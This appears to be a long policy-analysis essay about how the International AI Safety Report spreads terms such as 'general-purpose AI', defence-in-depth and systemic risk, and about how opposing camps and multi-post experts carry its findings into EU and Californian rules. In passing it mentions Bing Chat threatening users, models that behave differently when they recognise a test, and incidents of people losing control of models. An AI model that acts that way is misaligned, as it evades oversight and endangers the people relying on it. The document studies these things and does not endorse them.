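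The risk categories have kept their names, but their contents have changed. Bengio and colleagues cover eight risks in the 2026 edition, down from 13. The systemic category shrank most, from six risks to two: effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The phrase "the Report's systemic risks" may or may not include copyright infringement, depending on the edition.

### Where "general-purpose AI" came from

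The EU did not take this term from the Report, since negotiators in Brussels were already arguing about it in 2022. That year the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a definition in its position on the AI Act. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes that definition, which covers systems meant for "generally applicable functions" such as recognising speech or answering questions. A rival definition covered systems adaptable to many uses for which they were not specifically designed.

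*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) says that the concept of general-purpose AI was "rarely employed" before the EU began work on the AI Act. The early definitions left many companies unsure whether their systems qualified. In a survey the paper cites, 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose AI and 13% weren't sure.

The European Parliament had approved the final text of the EU AI Act by the time the interim edition of the Report came out in May 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). The Report's simpler definition covers any model that can perform, or be adapted to perform, "a wide variety of tasks".

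The phrase "perform a wide variety of tasks" probably came from the Bletchley summit. In their declaration of November 2023, governments used it to describe frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The interim edition uses the same phrase and also limits its focus to AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems then available. The Report's mandate also came from the summit. EU law may still have influenced the Report indirectly, because it had made the term "general-purpose AI" familiar and the EU took part at Bletchley, but Bengio does not credit the AI Act where he introduces the definition.

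The Report's team could have used "foundation model", a term American researchers often prefer. Rishi Bommasani, who has contributed to every edition, was the lead author of the 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term. The team instead chose the term governments were using, perhaps because governments were the Report's readers.

The Report and EU law still don't cover quite the same models. In 2025 the European Commission set a practical test for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Training must have used more than 10²³ computing operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 fails this test because its outputs are predicted structures of proteins and other molecules. Bengio's team counts it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology. A finding in the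 Report about "general-purpose AI" may therefore concern a model that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI don't cover.

The definition of general-purpose AI in the UN panel's report is better evidence of the Report's influence. It refers to the ability "to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks". The Report's definition also mentions adaptation, but the Bletchley sentence does not, so the panel very likely took its wording from the Report.

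Abbreviating "general-purpose AI" makes the term harder to trace, because a search for "GPAI" would also find other uses. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* shortens the Report's term this way. Lawyers also use "GPAI" for the EU's rules, and on OECD.AI it stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

### Defence-in-depth

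Engineers used the term "defence-in-depth" for layered safeguards in nuclear power stations and computer networks long before anyone applied it to AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the American nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for independent and redundant layers, including physical barriers and emergency response.

The term was already in use in AI safety before the Report existed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains it with the "Swiss cheese model", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and several slices together stop what one would let through. The slices include a company's safety culture and openness as well as technical checks. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the writing group for the interim edition of the Report, which also mentions the Swiss cheese model.

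The International AI Safety Reports, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gave the term "defence in depth" more prominence over time. The Second Key Update of November 2025 makes it the first highlight and describes three layers of technical safeguards: training a model to avoid harmful behaviour, filtering what it produces, and monitoring how people use it. The update also names a fourth layer, society's ability to withstand harm, but leaves it for the next edition. The February 2026 report extended the idea to organisational and social measures, which brought the term closer to its meaning in nuclear safety. It also cautioned that defence in depth helps less with systemic risks.

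Engineers also mean that the layers must be independent, and this part is easy to lose. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a safety technique that fails with probability 0.01. If a second technique is equally good and fails independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if the same weakness always defeats both, the probability stays at 0.01. A policymaker who hears only "use several layers" might count a company's safeguards without asking whether one trick could defeat them all.

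The Report has had a small influence on the words and ideas that others use. The Singapore Consensus credits it with inspiring a layered model of research, but few other documents credit it in this way. A regulator who asks for defence-in-depth could have learned the term from cybersecurity rather than from the Report.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most advanced models, while the International AI Safety Report applies it to the effects of widespread AI use. The Report notes this difference in a footnote. Job losses from widespread use, for example, are a systemic risk under the Report's definition but not the Act's.

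Suppose a thousand companies each replace ten clerks with AI, using dozens of models, many of them small and cheap. This is clearly a systemic risk in the Report's sense, because the harm comes from how widely companies use the technology. It probably isn't one in the Act's sense, because the most advanced models aren't needed to cause it. If the same 10,000 clerks lost their jobs because one new model was the first that could do all their work, a lawyer could argue that the Act's definition applied, since it includes effects on "society as a whole". Even then, job losses are not among the four risks that the Code requires every company to assess.

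The difference also runs the other way:

| Example | In the Report's sense | In the Act's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies replace clerks with ordinary models | Systemic | Probably not systemic |
| A leading model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Not systemic (malicious use) | Systemic |
| People lose control of a highly advanced AI system | Not systemic (a malfunction) | Systemic |
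| Heavy use of AI weakens people's critical thinking | Systemic | Unclear, since simpler models could have the same effect |

A shared vocabulary can help governments reach agreements with little substance. For example, a labour minister and an official in the EU's AI Office could both sign a statement that governments must reduce systemic risks from AI. The minister might expect money for retraining, while the official expects companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. They would discover that they disagreed only when someone had to write a budget or a rule.

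### Three objections

Most of these terms were in use before the assessments, including "general-purpose AI", defence-in-depth and, for the most part, the three kinds of risk. An assessment can still spread a term it didn't invent, or attach a particular meaning to it. For example, "general-purpose AI" was a common term by 2026, but the wording of the UN panel's definition closely follows the Report's. When a term is older than the assessment, showing influence therefore requires a closer comparison of meanings, and the evidence usually supports a weaker claim.

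Another objection is that people can share words without sharing beliefs. "Systemic risk" and the UN panel's half of the evidence dilemma are both examples. Adopting a term shows at most that people accepted a way of posing the problem, but a shared term can still influence a discussion without producing agreement. When California's legislative staff described their dispute as an evidence dilemma, they made it a question of when the state should act on uncertain risks. Someone who thought the risks were imaginary would have rejected that question.

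Critics also object that a frame can narrow debate. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the Report's first full edition, the safety researcher Roel Dobbe finds the Report's conclusions informative but argues that reliability and safety are different. For example, hiring software can reliably apply the criteria an employer chose and still treat applicants unfairly. That harm is easy to miss in the Report's first two categories, malicious use and malfunctions, because it involves neither. Dobbe was later an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

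In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about the UN panel's definition of AI, which he compares with three earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU AI Act restored the reference to design, but the UN panel left it out again and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording hides the people who build AI and will carry that omission into policy.

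His comparison is careful, but his prediction about policy is so far unconfirmed. He also quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so its members saw human responsibility despite the definition. The first full edition of the Report states even more directly that people's choices will determine AI's future.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the Report's choice of subjects. The Report's 2026 edition says it concentrates on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientists understand least. By that reasoning, a harm with good evidence, such as bias, deserves less space. The Report also leaves out most of AI's benefits. It states both limits openly, and the UN panel covers benefits and many of the omitted harms, so a government that reads both assessments gets a wider view. But a ministry that picks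 up only the Report's vocabulary may not learn about these omissions.

### What a sound test would require

To test properly whether a term spread from the Report, researchers would start with a fixed collection of policy documents from before and after January 2025. They would choose the terms in advance, including some from the Report that don't seem to have spread. They would also search for older names for the same idea, such as the "Collingridge dilemma". If "evidence dilemma" only replaced an older name, officials may have changed their vocabulary without changing how they think.

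People who don't know where each passage came from should then judge its meaning. For the evidence dilemma, they would record whether a passage mentions the drawbacks of acting early, of waiting, or both. The collection should include passages in several languages, since both assessments have executive summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and a distinctive English phrase may become an ordinary one in translation.

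Researchers would also have to separate contributors to the Report from everyone else, because use by outsiders is much better evidence that an idea has spread. To show an effect on policy, they would need to find a decision that changed when the vocabulary did. For example, a ministry that began to write about the evidence dilemma might also have started requiring companies to report incidents.

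## How do opposing camps use the same findings?

People who disagree about AI policy can quote the same assessment because its writers report the evidence on both sides and don't say what governments should do. A minister who wants new rules can quote a possible harm, one who opposes them can quote the doubt about how likely it is, and both may be quoting accurately. The clearest example is the argument over whether regulation should wait for proof of harm, in which both camps included people who had worked on the same edition of the Report. In the disputes over downloadable models and over slowing AI development, the camps have made little use of the assessments.

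### Why more science can sharpen a dispute

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the science policy scholar Sarewitz (2004) argued that research often gives each side of a political dispute more facts to support its position. Scientists can study a complicated problem in many ways, and each way produces sound facts. Nobody can combine all the facts into one complete picture, so people have to choose among them, and they tend to choose the ones that matter most given their own values. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". He wrote that where causes are complex, "all uses of facts are selective", which includes the ways honest people use them.

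One of his examples closely resembles the AI case. Oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, and biologists feared the noise would harm whales. The US National Research Council studied the question but could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it proved them right to object.

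His other main example is the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. More than 175,000 ballots seemed to show either too many votes or none. An unofficial newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for a valid ballot, so even vote counting, which looks purely technical, could not settle the result by itself. The courts settled the election in 36 days without agreement on the true count. Sarewitz concluded that politics has to deal with a conflict of values before science can do much to help.

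The Carnegie Endowment took nearly the opposite view of the Report in 2024, calling a shared, science-based picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action". Which view is right probably depends on the question. Researchers can measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a clear answer should change what both camps say about testing. They can't measure the chance of losing control of a future AI system in the same way, so people's answers depend more on their attitudes to risk.

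Sarewitz's advice that governments settle their values first is also hard to follow when a decision is due next month, and it does little to help them find practical alternatives. Sarewitz himself made a similar complaint when Lövbrand and Öberg called for more philosophical discussion of the limits of science. *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 2005) argues that recognising how facts and values mix "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

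### Brokers, arbiters and advocates

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, sorts experts by how they affect a decision-maker's choices. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to one, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen them and leaves the decision to someone else. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website that lists destinations without recommending one. He thinks advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if it were science.

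The Report is closer to what Pielke calls a science arbiter, which answers factual questions for decision-makers, than to an honest broker. It describes technical safeguards, but its writers must stay neutral on policy, so they can't compare the likely results of a licensing system and a disclosure law. Somebody else has to work out the policy options, and that person is often an advocate.

Staying out of policy doesn't protect an assessment from the charge of stealth advocacy. Pielke has made that charge against the IPCC, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. A critic of the Report might point to the conclusion of the interim edition, where Bengio and his co-writers wrote that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks.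 This sounds like advice, but most people who want stronger evidence before regulating would also agree to more research.

### The case for evidence first

The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy grew out of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported a sudden rise that year in calls for evidence-based policy. Many came from people who opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

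Five days before the veto, 17 researchers made the most careful version of this argument. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They said scientists still understood little about how the models work or affect society, so a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk could do more harm than good. It might also cover the wrong models. The EU and the United States had both set thresholds based on computing power, and the researchers saw no solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

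They wanted to judge each danger by its marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. If a criminal can already find the same instructions online, restricting the model has drawbacks and may not prevent any harm.

Bommasani and colleagues still favoured some action. They thought that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions to policy responses. This is attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will soon help build weapons could agree on what to do if a test showed that it could.

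### The reply: the evidence may never arrive

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is skewed, so requiring a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect certain risks.

They give three reasons. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias remains in its word choices. Finally, a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that killed its crew.

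Casper and colleagues print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a climate sceptic's 1990 paper and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. All three call for more evidence before anyone acts. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because sometimes the evidence is thin. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which also criticises the industry's influence on research, notes another limit to the comparison: some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products, though perhaps for selfish reasons.

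Their best argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rules. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. *Process regulation* limits how developers go about their work, and includes duties to keep and share records, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Poor scientific understanding can be a fair reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing information.

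Without such rules, companies may have good reason not to collect evidence. The paper quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help the other side in court. A government that waits for proof could therefore wait indefinitely, because the people best placed to find it would rather not record it.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one, a government institute.

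The reply has weak points too. It calls the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms, but doesn't estimate the cost. The distinction between the two kinds of rules can also be unclear. A duty to hire an outside assessor is a process rule, but if few qualified assessors exist, it could delay a product as effectively as a ban.

They also accuse five of the 17 researchers of not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. The statement's website later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. Readers should have had that information, though the ties don't show that the researchers' arguments are wrong.

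The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules, and the 2024 statement supports more transparency. Bommasani later helped lead the California Report, which recommended several of the same process rules. The camps still disagree mostly about powers such as stopping a release, where a mistake in either direction would do much more harm.

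### What each camp took from the Report

Seven of the 17 researchers had contributed to the interim edition of the Report, among them Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe. Stephen Casper was also in the writing group. They had read and helped to summarise much of the same research but still disagreed about how much proof a law needs, which is consistent with Sarewitz's argument.

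The table shows what each side in three disputes could take from the assessments. The lines on the first two disputes come from the January 2025 edition of the Report, and those on the third come from the February 2026 edition and the UN panel.

| Dispute | Useful to people who want restrictions | Useful to their opponents | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating before harm is proven | Waiting could leave society unprepared | Early measures could prove ineffective or unnecessary | Early-warning systems and risk management may ease the dilemma |
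| Restricting models with downloadable weights | Nobody can recall every copy or make every user install a safety update | Open release helps research, innovation and the search for flaws | The comparison should be with the risk that already exists |
| Slowing frontier development | Safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities | AI could not yet reliably automate long or complex tasks | Better safeguards would also narrow the gap, and capabilities were improving quickly |

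People on both sides of the first dispute have cited the Report. The California Report's answer to the evidence dilemma is disclosure, which can appeal to both camps because it commits a government to rather little.

Casper and colleagues quote the interim edition on a narrower point, that researchers always study AI systems in settings that differ from the changing real world. They reasonably use this to argue that some harms will go unnoticed because they are hard to study. But they don't mention that a government would face the same difficulty in finding out whether its new rules had worked. They also don't quote the interim edition's sentence about the precautionary principle, which would have helped their case more.

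The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, led by Zoe Lofgren of California, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. The interim edition, published three months earlier, partly supported this claim. It said that AI-enabled biological attacks could emerge, though researchers debated how likely they were. The quoted sentence leaves out that an international group of experts thought the danger possible.

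### Models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it and remove its safeguards. The January 2025 edition described the benefits and dangers of this, and reported broad agreement that a release should be judged by its marginal risk.

The two camps seem to have helped write this part of the Report more than they have used it as a source. Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote a February 2024 paper that proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models and found the existing research insufficient to do so for most kinds of misuse. Elizabeth Seger was lead author on a 2023 paper that argued some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists all four as authors. Both papers came out before the interim edition, so neither could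 cite the Report.

Despite the apparent agreement on marginal risk, people can still disagree about what to compare a new model with. Suppose five models come out in turn, and each raises the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point over the model before it. Someone who compares each model with the previous one will find five small risks, while someone who compares the last model with the world before any of them will find a risk of five percentage points. Both could say they were following the Report's approach.

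No clear case has emerged in which a campaigner or government on either side based its argument on the Report's passage. *Guardrails for growth*, from a British committee, calls for stronger safeguards before companies release weights, but its summary mentions neither assessment. People in this dispute can directly use the research, or tests by safety institutes, which are usually newer.

### Slowing the frontier

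The 2026 dispute over the speed of AI development has also made little use of the assessments. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It mentions neither the Report nor the UN panel. Dawn Song, who commented on the statement's website, was a lead author on the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard and advised on the Report's interim edition. Her comment supports her concern with evidence from her own evaluation work, two tests of AI agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws, rather than from an international assessment.

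In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance could handle. Other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had made nearly the same point two months earlier. The central warning on its web page was that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The similarity is too general to show that Amodei took the idea from the panel, since people in his own company measure both capabilities and safeguards.

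Opponents of a slowdown could also use the panel's warning, because the gap between safeguards and capabilities can close if safeguards improve faster or if capabilities grow more slowly. A government that wants to keep developing AI could quote the warning in full and then announce more money for safety research. Anyone who cites the warning to support a slowdown also has to argue that safeguards can't catch up in time and that enough companies and countries would slow down together.

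Opponents could find a more useful line in the February 2026 edition of the Report, which said that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. On its own, this line suggests that automated AI research is a distant worry. But the same edition found that the programming tasks agents could reliably finish had roughly tripled in length in a year. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so quoting the February line without its date would badly mislead people.

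### Was the Report too negative?

The best-known complaint about the Report's balance came from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of its Expert Advisory Panel, who recorded the only two dissenting notes in the interim edition. In the first he called the general tone "excessively negative". He recognised that the text says the future of AI isn't predetermined, but worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers. In the second he asked that future editions assess AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

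A month before publication, Seoighe had said the Report would be crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate AI, according to the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, so he was not hostile to the project or to regulation. His first note is more about how the findings would affect readers than about whether they were accurate. If the findings convince a minister that nothing will help, the minister has little reason to act.

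Bengio didn't answer the note directly. In his own note in the same edition, he wrote that discussing capabilities and risks in a balanced way had been "especially important" to him. The report itself offers a better defence, since it says early on that it focuses on risks and doesn't try to assess all of AI's benefits. Its conclusion also names possible gains in medicine, education and productivity, and says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

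Others liked the tone. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of Australia's CSIRO, who called the interim edition "brave and insightful". Fox was Australia's member of the same panel as Seoighe, so her praise was not an outside assessment.

By January 2025, Seoighe's position had moved closer to the Report's own defence. He told Silicon Republic that the Report's focus was to ask "what can go wrong?" (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025). He also said the team had dealt with Ireland's objection about human rights in later versions, and that Susan Leavy, an Irish AI ethicist, had joined the core writing group, but he didn't say whether the tone had improved.

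The complaint about tone is partly right. Listing AI's risks does not make the Report biased against AI, but people who read nothing else may decide against using the technology. Some politicians quote the Report as a general verdict on AI, which the Report says it cannot provide.

### Selective citation and fair emphasis

A quotation from a long assessment can reasonably be judged misleading if the omitted text would change what a reasonable reader concludes about the point at issue. Omission alone isn't enough, because everyone who quotes a long assessment leaves out almost all of it.

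The Irish Examiner's summary of the 2026 edition reports limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people. It also reports that AI-generated content has become harder to recognise, and that in one study 77% of participants mistook text from ChatGPT for human writing. A campaigner against deepfake pornography can fairly quote the passage on deepfakes and leave out political manipulation, which is a different subject. A technology company that quotes only the "limited evidence" to argue that manipulation isn't a threat is citing selectively, because content that people can't recognise as artificial is also harder to count.

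A quotation can also mislead by changing the strength of a claim. "Could emerge" may become "will emerge", or "little evidence of harm" may become "evidence of little harm". The second change is especially tempting when researchers have barely studied the harm.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) applies Pielke's roles to the evidence people cite in public comments on US AI policy. Issue advocates bring evidence that narrows the possible solutions, while honest brokers bring evidence that represents diverse views and emerging science. By that standard, one-sided quotation is normal for an advocate, and a regulator who expects it can ask the other side for its own quotations. The greater danger is that one side supplies nearly all the material. The paper cites earlier work on "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume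 and complexity of what they submit.

Selective citation spreads an assessment to more readers. Legislators who would never open a 200-page document may read one paragraph of it in a staff analysis, and an opponent can then look up the context that was left out. This corrects a misleading citation only if someone checks and both camps accept the document as a reasonable source.

The Report could lose that acceptance if one camp did most of the quoting. Its most visible users in policy, such as the California legislature's staff and the Australian minister Andrew Charlton, have cited it to support action on AI risks. Prominent opponents of regulation have more often complained that evidence is lacking than cited an assessment's findings on where it is lacking. If this continues, they may come to see the Report as the other side's document, even though its findings on weak evidence would help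 their case.

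## Do experts who hold several posts carry the findings into policy?

A few experts have worked on the Report while helping to write rules or advice for governments, and some of its findings probably reached policy through them. The surviving records rarely show whether these people drew on the Report's findings or on views they already held. The question matters most for the EU's Code of Practice, because five of the 13 people who led the drafting also had a named role in the Report's first full edition.

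### Epistemic communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on how governments coordinate their policies, gave political science its standard account of how experts influence states. An epistemic community, as he defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that policymakers need to understand. Its members share:

- values that give them a reason to act
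- beliefs about what causes a problem and what would solve it
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a policy project that they think will make people better off

Members of an interest group may share values and a project but not beliefs about causes. One of Haas's examples is whaling, where whale scientists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the rules. He would expect the scientists, but not the other two groups, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A whole profession, such as economics, is too broad to count as an epistemic community, though a narrower group such as Keynesian economists may qualify.

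The Report's contributors as a whole don't meet this definition. In the January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bommasani, one of the writers, had signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence before major laws, while Bengio has urged governments to act. The definition better fits a smaller group, those who believe that people could lose control of advanced AI and want governments to require safeguards.

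Haas expects governments to consult such a community when they are uncertain, especially after a shock. Its members then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, which makes their influence last. Governments that listen to the same community should end up with similar policies. But leaders may also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to share the blame if it goes wrong. In the same collection, a study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War found that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl".

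Some of this fits AI, since the Report left clearer traces in the technical drafts of the Code than in the declarations that governments negotiated in Paris and New Delhi. The prediction about similar policies is harder to judge. The Code and California's SB 53 both require companies to have a safety framework, and two people worked on both the Code and the California Report. But leading companies had already promised such frameworks in Seoul, so the similarity has another good explanation.

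### Who has held which posts?

The table relies on the contributor lists in the Report's two full editions, the British government's list of panel members, and the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The names of the California Report's authors come from the Carnegie Endowment's page on it.

| Person | Role in the Report | Other posts |
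|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of every edition | Chair of the Code's group on technical safeguards, 2024–25; co-chair of the UN panel since March 2026; member of the EU's AI Act Scientific Panel, 2026 |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead Writer, January 2025 edition; Special Adviser to the Chair, February–July 2025 | Vice-chair of the Code's group on technical safeguards, 2024–25 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | No listed post; thanked in the January 2025 edition | Vice-chair of the Code's group on technical safeguards, 2024–25; before that, adviser to Britain's technology secretary and co-founder of its safety institute |
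| Nuria Oliver | Spain's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, listed in January and July 2025 | Co-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, 2024–25 |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer for every edition | Vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, 2024–25; lead writer of the California Report, June 2025 |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior Adviser, both full editions | Chair of the Code's group on governance inside companies, 2024–25; member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI |
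| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer, February 2026 edition | Vice-chair of the Code's group on governance inside companies, 2024–25; member of the EU's AI Act Scientific Panel, 2026 |
| Scott Singer | Writer, February 2026 edition | Lead writer of the California Report, June 2025 |
| Anka Reuel | No listed post | Vice-chair of the Code's group on governance inside companies, 2024–25; contributor to the California Report, June 2025 |
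| Amandeep Singh Gill | The UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, listed in January and July 2025 | UN under-secretary-general who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat |

Singer wasn't listed among the Report's writers until the edition after January 2025, and he had already helped write the California Report by then, so his later post can't explain what California took from the January 2025 edition. Rajkumar worked closely with Bengio and Privitera on the Code, but an acknowledgement doesn't make him a contributor to the Report. Reuel connects the Code with the California Report but has no listed role in the Report, so ideas could pass between those two documents without going through it.

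The Code could have influenced the Report's narrower scope in 2026, given when Privitera worked on each. He advised Bengio on the plan for that edition from February to July 2025, while both men were finishing the Code, which has a short list of risks. Bengio and colleagues give other reasons for the narrower scope, and those reasons may fully explain it.

Besides Bengio, four of the UN panel's 40 members are listed as contributors to the Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Experts who hold posts in two assessments do not have a dual role in the strict sense, because neither post involves making policy.

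The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel is closer to policy. Its 60 members advise the AI Office on enforcing the Act and can alert the office to systemic risks, as the Act defines them. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. This is much what Haas would predict after a shock. Five members have had formal roles in the Report: Bengio, Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz, Mantas Mazeika and Charlotte Stix. Another six, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. If the Report comes to influence how the EU enforces its rules, it could well be through these 11 people.

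A list like this can exaggerate how closely connected the field is, because it includes only people who hold several posts. Most of the 96 contributors to the January 2025 edition are not on the list.

### The study of 230,737 papers

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, tested on a much larger scale whether a few scientists dominate the evidence that reaches international organisations. They used the Overton database to find papers that these organisations had cited in policy documents, then matched the papers to author records in Scopus, a database of scholarly publications. This gave them 230,737 papers, cited from 2015 to 2023, which they sorted into 23 subjects.

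The researchers divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so each of four co-authors received a quarter. They then ranked the authors in each subject by their total credit and counted down from the top until the group accounted for 30% of the cited papers. They called these authors "policy-influential scientists".

In climate modelling, the group had only 258 members, 0.62% of the authors. At least 97 of them had also written for the IPCC. International organisations have cited only 0.71% of the papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited rose above 10% if one of its authors already had eight or more papers cited in policy documents. The leading scientists' papers were cited by 1.73 times as many organisations, on average, as other cited papers.

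In data science and AI, by contrast, it took 3.5% of authors to reach the same 30%, and the 300 most cited had no clear core who wrote papers together. So in the years just before the Report, AI had no tight group like the one that dominated climate advice. The Report and the bodies around it may have created one since, but the data stop in 2023.

Asatani and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the scientists' standing from that of their subjects. They paired climate papers by leading scientists with very similar papers by other people, published no more than a year apart. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1% of the leading scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap.

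This comparison can't show that relationships caused the citations, because two papers on the same subject can still differ in quality or in the prestige of the journal. It is also partly circular, because the researchers identified the leading scientists by counting how many of their papers were cited in policy documents, then found that policy documents cited these scientists' papers more often. The IPCC link has a similar problem, since a scientist may be invited to write for the IPCC because policymakers already cite her work. Citation counts also can't show whether a paper changed a decision.

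### How findings could travel with people

Experts have the most direct influence when they draft the rules themselves. According to the European Commission, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code, so a chair who knew a finding from the Report could turn it into a proposed duty within days. The drafters still had to deal with hundreds of comments from companies and other groups. Bommasani and Singer had less direct influence on the law in California, because legislators could choose which of their recommendations to adopt.

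Testimony is easier to trace because it usually leaves a public record. Bengio and Ressa have briefed the United Nations General Assembly on the UN panel's work, and a transcript exists. Anyone can compare the transcript with what the panel wrote and check whether a delegation repeated what they said.

Private briefings leave much less evidence. When the UK government announced the Report's founding rules in February 2024, its technology secretary was in Montréal for talks with Bengio, but the announcement does not include what the minister learned. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, so their advice may be equally hard to trace. Confidentiality is reasonable when they discuss a company's unreleased model, but outsiders may never know whether anyone cited the Report.

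People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Rajkumar was a researcher at Mila, Bengio's institute, before he advised the British government and then helped lead work on the Code. Alexander Zacherl helped build the technical team at Britain's safety institute and later became a vice-chair of the Code's group on risk assessment, but he has no listed role in the Report. If the Code's rules on testing resemble British practice, his move is a more direct explanation than anything Bengio's team published.

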